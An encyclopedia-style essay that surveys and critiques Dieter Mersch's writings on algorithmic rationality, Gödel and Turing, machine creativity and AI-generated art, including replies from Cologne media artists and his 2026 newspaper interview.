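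In the manifesto's thirteenth thesis, Henke and colleagues also state flatly that nobody can turn the practices of aesthetic thought into algorithms or programs. Mersch argued for this at greater length in his papers on computing from the same years. Just before the closing thesis, Henke and colleagues write that doubt produces "aesthetic reflexivity", Mersch's name for the way a work of art also questions what art is. He later used it as a test for art made by machines.

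## Writings on computation and artificial intelligence (2017–2026)

While still in Zurich, Mersch began a project he calls a critique of algorithmic rationality, which took him back to the mathematics of his student years. He uses "critique" in Kant's sense. Kant wanted to establish what reason can know and where it oversteps its limits, and Mersch asks the same about computation. The project began with an essay in 2017 and continued with two papers on machine creativity (2019 and 2020), *Humanismen und Antihumanismen* ("Humanisms and Antihumanisms", 2024), *Kann KI Kunst?* ("Can AI Do Art?", 2025) and a further book that he discussed with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in November 2026.

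*Digital Criticism* (Mersch, 2017), the first essay, is mostly about the internet. Mersch traces the success of the personal computer to the Californian counterculture of the 1970s, which mistook the machine for a tool of liberation. He compares the mass of claims online with two earlier crises. Greek sophists taught people to argue for anything, and Plato and Aristotle responded by looking for standards within language. Printing later let people publish almost anything, and scientists responded by demanding repeatable experiments. Mersch thought the internet likewise needed a "critique of algorithmic reason", and that nobody had written one yet.

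Companies were using mathematical procedures to delete false news, and Mersch doubted that such procedures could handle irony or a court case that depends on its particular details. One of his reasons was that digital logic is strictly binary and leaves no room for vagueness. This reason is weak, because computers can store values such as 0.7 in binary, and spam filters have used such probabilities for decades.

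### The argument of 2019

In 2017 Mersch described the mathematical treatment of society as a form of power. *Kreativität und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) instead asks what computers can do in principle. Kittler had called people who couldn't program illiterate. Mersch replies that the limits of computing lie in mathematics that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing worked out in the 1930s, not in programming languages.

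Mersch defines algorithmic rationality as the set of formal operations that cut the world into separate units, turn these into data and process the data by computable rules. By this definition, every program, including a neural network, is a mathematical machine, and a Turing machine could do the same work given enough time. Mathematics is wider than algorithmic rationality because it includes problems that no algorithm can solve.

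The next step is Gödel's theorem of 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and any consistent system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Turing found a similar limit for machines in 1936. Most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers also have no program that computes them, because there are far more such functions than programs. Programs are finite texts, so they can all be put in a numbered list, but Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list can contain every function.

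A mathematician can respond to Gödel by adding an unprovable truth as a new axiom. The stronger system has unprovable truths of its own, so the process starts again. Mersch argues that no general rule governs the move from one system to the next, and that it takes a "leap", an act of invention. Mathematics therefore rests partly on what he calls a "poetics of findings".

Mersch turns last to art. Programmers who want creative machines usually aim for new, surprising or interesting results, which they get by varying existing works statistically and adding some randomness. Mersch thinks this produces pointless leaps, whereas an artist's leap responds to a situation and also changes what counts as art. This second feature is the aesthetic reflexivity he had written about in Zurich.

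### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's work shows no machine can equal the human mind, because a machine can't prove its own Gödel sentence but a human mathematician can see that it is true. Mersch concedes that this argument is disputed and proves nothing by itself. The usual objection is that the mathematician sees only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. Mersch also reports Gödel's own, more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that neither people nor machines can ever solve.

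Mersch still finds it "highly improbable" that machines can match human thought, because he doesn't see how anyone could reconstruct meaning, embodiment or socially shared knowledge in formal terms. These doubts are serious, but they come from philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, not from Gödel. Dreyfus held that people think with their whole bodies, and Searle imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Mersch rests his conclusion on such objections, although earlier in the same article he had said that they were right but didn't reach the mathematical foundations.

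Uncomputable functions don't help much either, since nothing suggests that people can compute them. The busy beaver function, for example, gives the longest time that a program of a given size can run before it stops. No algorithm can produce all its values, and people haven't produced them either. An online collaboration established the fifth value, 47,176,870 steps, in 2024, and its members needed a computer to check the proof.

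### Turing's oracle

Mersch's account of the leap between systems relies on Turing's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939. In it, Turing studied what happens when a mathematician keeps strengthening a system in the way just described. Mersch's second paper, *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), presents the thesis's "oracle" as Turing's name for the intuition that carries a mathematician from one system to the next.

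Turing's text doesn't support this. Moving to the next system is mechanical. Given the axioms and rules, a program can write a sentence stating that they are consistent, add it as an axiom and repeat. It can also combine all the finite stages into one system and continue from there. The difficulty is with the labels for these infinite stages. Some labels describe a proper sequence of stages and others only seem to, and no program can tell in every case which is which. Turing said that telling them apart takes intuition.

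He also found that, with the right label, the strengthened system can prove any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical test". The label encodes the statement, so recognising that the label is valid is as hard as recognising that the statement is true, and the result does not get around Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The oracle belongs to a different part of the thesis, and Turing didn't use it to get from one system to the next. He imagined a device that answers a class of questions no machine can answer, and said nothing about its nature except that it isn't a machine. He used it to define still harder problems, and showed that some questions can't be answered even by a machine equipped with an oracle.

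Mersch could partly repair his argument by dropping the oracle and keeping the labels, since there is no general rule for recognising a valid label. He already quotes the passage he would need, in which Turing describes intuition as spontaneous judgments that are often, "but by no means invariably", correct. But the theorem rules out only a program that is always right, so it allows one that judges well and sometimes errs, as mathematicians do. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that such theorems have no bearing on the intelligence of a machine that isn't supposed to be infallible.

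### The portrait of Edmond de Belamy

Mersch's main example of machine art is a blurry portrait of a man who never existed, which Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. Obvious, a group of three Frenchmen, made it with two neural networks and 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. The generator network produces images, the discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from the real portraits, and each improves in response to the other. Obvious signed the picture with part of the formula used to make it.

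In the 2020 paper, Mersch calls this kind of process plagiarism and mistakenly says that both networks receive the same material. The generator starts from random numbers and never receives the paintings, only a signal of how its attempts fell short. The result still stays close to the old portraits because the discriminator scores images higher when they resemble them, so his complaint about the style still holds.

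Mersch is more persuasive on judgment. The discriminator checks whether an image looks typical, which doesn't tell anyone whether the image is worth making. Max Bense, a philosopher in Stuttgart, had tried to solve this problem in the 1960s by adapting a formula from the mathematician George David Birkhoff, who divided a work's order by its complexity to get its aesthetic value. The computer artist Frieder Nake believed in such measures as a young man, but audiences told him that judging art took a living, experienced person. In 2012, Nake admitted that they had been right. Georg Nees, another pioneer, stopped his machine when the drawings became too chaotic, so Nees was doing the judging.

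According to Mersch, art requires reflexivity, but a machine has only recursion, the repeated application of a procedure to its own results. Reflexivity involves thinking about an object, about the act of thinking and about the way one is thinking, and moving freely among the three. Malevich's *Black Square* meets this requirement because it is a picture about pictures. A program could print the same square, but Mersch says the gesture would be pointless for a machine.

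The Belamy portrait might also pass the test of reflexivity. It shows a member of an invented aristocratic family and has a formula in place of the artist's name. "Belamy" plays on the French "bel ami", or "good friend", in reference to Ian Goodfellow, who invented this kind of paired network. As a joke about authorship and the art market, the portrait isn't obviously worse than many that museums own. Mersch could reply that three men made the joke and the networks only made the picture. That seems right, but then reflexivity tests what people do with an image, so it can't show that an image made with AI isn't art.

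### A reply from Cologne

Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn (2020), of the Academy of Media Arts in Cologne, make a similar point at greater length in *Kommentar*. They agree with much of Mersch's paper, including that current AI isn't creative or conscious and that his examples can fairly be called psychedelic kitsch. None of their students wanted to make anything like the Belamy portrait, although they argued for a long time about why it had sold. Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn also correct Mersch's reference to networks with thousands upon thousands of layers, noting that GPT-3, the largest language model they discuss, had 96.

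Their main objection to the mathematics is that Gödel and Turing proved results about all cases. A theorem that no algorithm can decide every question of some kind implies little about how well a particular algorithm will do on the questions it encounters, especially if it learns and interacts with its surroundings. The theorems are also about truth, completeness and consistency, and human thinking isn't mainly about these.

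They also deny that algorithms lack reflexivity, since programs use their own earlier results to control their next steps, and some programming languages let a program inspect and change itself. They grant that this isn't human reflection. One of their technical examples is shaky, because they say self-reference separates the more powerful kind of recursion from the simpler kind, while textbooks attribute the difference to open-ended search. Even so, Mersch can no longer use self-reference alone to distinguish human reflection from algorithms, and has to say what more human reflection involves.

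Trogemann and colleagues think Mersch is asking the wrong question. They argue that a machine doesn't have to be creative for people to make art with it, and ask whether he accepts photography, where a dumb apparatus makes the picture. Their best example is *Jungle Memory* by Andreas Greiner, who trained a network on thousands of his own photographs of forests to generate new ones. Within weeks, the computing had used nearly as much electricity as a person in Germany uses in a year. Greiner and a colleague, Paul Rohlfs, then dug up a small hornbeam in the Hambach Forest and planted it in a museum garden in Goslar. The tree will have to live for 80 years and grow to about 23 metres to offset the emissions.

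Greiner's work examines its own medium and the resources it consumes, which is almost exactly what Mersch asks of art. Mersch had written that digital art is "exclusively ludic", a game without consequences, but Greiner's work shows that some digital art is not.

### "Can AI Do Art?"

*Kann KI Kunst?* expands the two papers into a book with 385 pages of text. Mersch (2025) deals only with images and chooses three examples, each made by a different method. Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer, made *Deep Dream* (2015) by using a network built to recognise pictures to alter them until dogs and eyes appeared all over them. *The Next Rembrandt* (2016) is an imaginary portrait based on 346 paintings. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'Opéra Spatial* (2022), an opera scene with a view of a distant city, by typing descriptions into the image generator Midjourney, and won a prize for it in Colorado.

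The passages on *The Next Rembrandt* connect with Mersch's books of 2002. The project's makers divided the pictures into pixels, measured the distances between facial features, and printed the result in relief on plastic. Mersch's criticism comes from looking at the object and does not depend on a theorem. He objects that the process separates the image from the painting as a material thing, and he notes that the imitation brushwork is smooth, without real strokes.

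He also complains that an AI image is never final, because another run would have produced a different one. This is an odd objection from an admirer of John Cage, whose pieces often change with every performance. In 2020, Mersch had tried to distinguish Cage's use of chance from the computer's by saying that computers generate chance by rules, while Cage set only a frame in which something improbable could happen. But Cage often followed strict rules, tossing coins to select sounds from charts. For *HPSCHD* (1969), a piece for harpsichords and tapes, he and the composer Lejaren Hiller used a computer to simulate the coin tosses.

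Mersch admits that the visible features he lists can't reliably separate AI images from human work. He therefore judges the images by how they were made, and from the start he calls them "productions", never works of art. This approach risks overlooking the human contribution, as Allen's picture shows. Allen used at least 624 prompts and then reworked the result in Photoshop. Even if the picture is trite, as Mersch plainly thinks, an account of its production has to include Allen's repeated rejection of earlier versions.

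### The 2026 interview and the new proofs

The interview appeared on 21 November 2026. 自由時報 gives the title of the book behind it in Chinese, roughly "A Bizarre, Unnatural Intelligence". Mersch says that he often uses AI himself and objects only to the mystique around it. In support of his argument, he also cites Alfred Tarski, the logician who showed that a rich enough formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. He says that AI can find patterns in data that people have missed, but that it can't step outside its mathematical framework and establish a new way of thinking.

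The newspaper's page also linked to a story about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and decades of work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, but in November 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 2.25. Another story on the page covered a proposed proof from Anthropic's model Claude of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions have no short method of calculation.

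These results are consistent with Gödel's theorem, which allows a machine to prove any number of things. But they contradict Mersch's claims in *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* that every mathematical proof requires creativity and that creativity can't be turned into an algorithm. One of these claims must be wrong, because either a machine made the creative leap the proofs required, or they required none and mathematicians need such leaps less often than Mersch thought. "Finding patterns in data" is also a poor description of a proof about every possible method, including methods nobody has tried.

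His narrower claim, about new ways of thinking, has not yet been refuted. Both proofs resolve questions that people had asked decades earlier, and neither is an example of a machine founding a new branch of mathematics. Very few mathematicians have founded one either, so this is a strange minimum requirement for thought.

Mersch also has a new argument about self-awareness, aimed at recent models that check and correct their own answers. He argues that if a computer tried to calculate its own working completely, each attempt would add another calculation to account for, like reflections between two facing mirrors. People, by contrast, just notice that they are thinking. But Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain a complete description of itself, and programmers write short programs that print their own text. The comparison is also uneven, because people who notice that they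 are thinking haven't calculated how their brains work. The argument therefore leaves open whether a machine is aware of anything.

Mersch worries most that people will expect less and less of themselves until machine output looks the same as thought. Lower expectations can't explain the machines' success in mathematics, since a proof has to meet the same standard whoever wrote it. His fear is more plausible for essays, journalism and art, which have no test as strict. He expects more clichés, less daring art, and scholarship that people quote without having understood it.

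His evidence comes from universities, where colleagues tell him that student essays have finally improved. He agrees that they are more readable, but he misses the unusual voice he used to find in a clumsy essay, or the muddled argument that approached a question in a way he hadn't thought of. These are a few teachers' impressions, and some of the clumsy essays surely had neither quality. But his worry doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do, because a student who hands in somebody else's brilliant essay has learned nothing from it.
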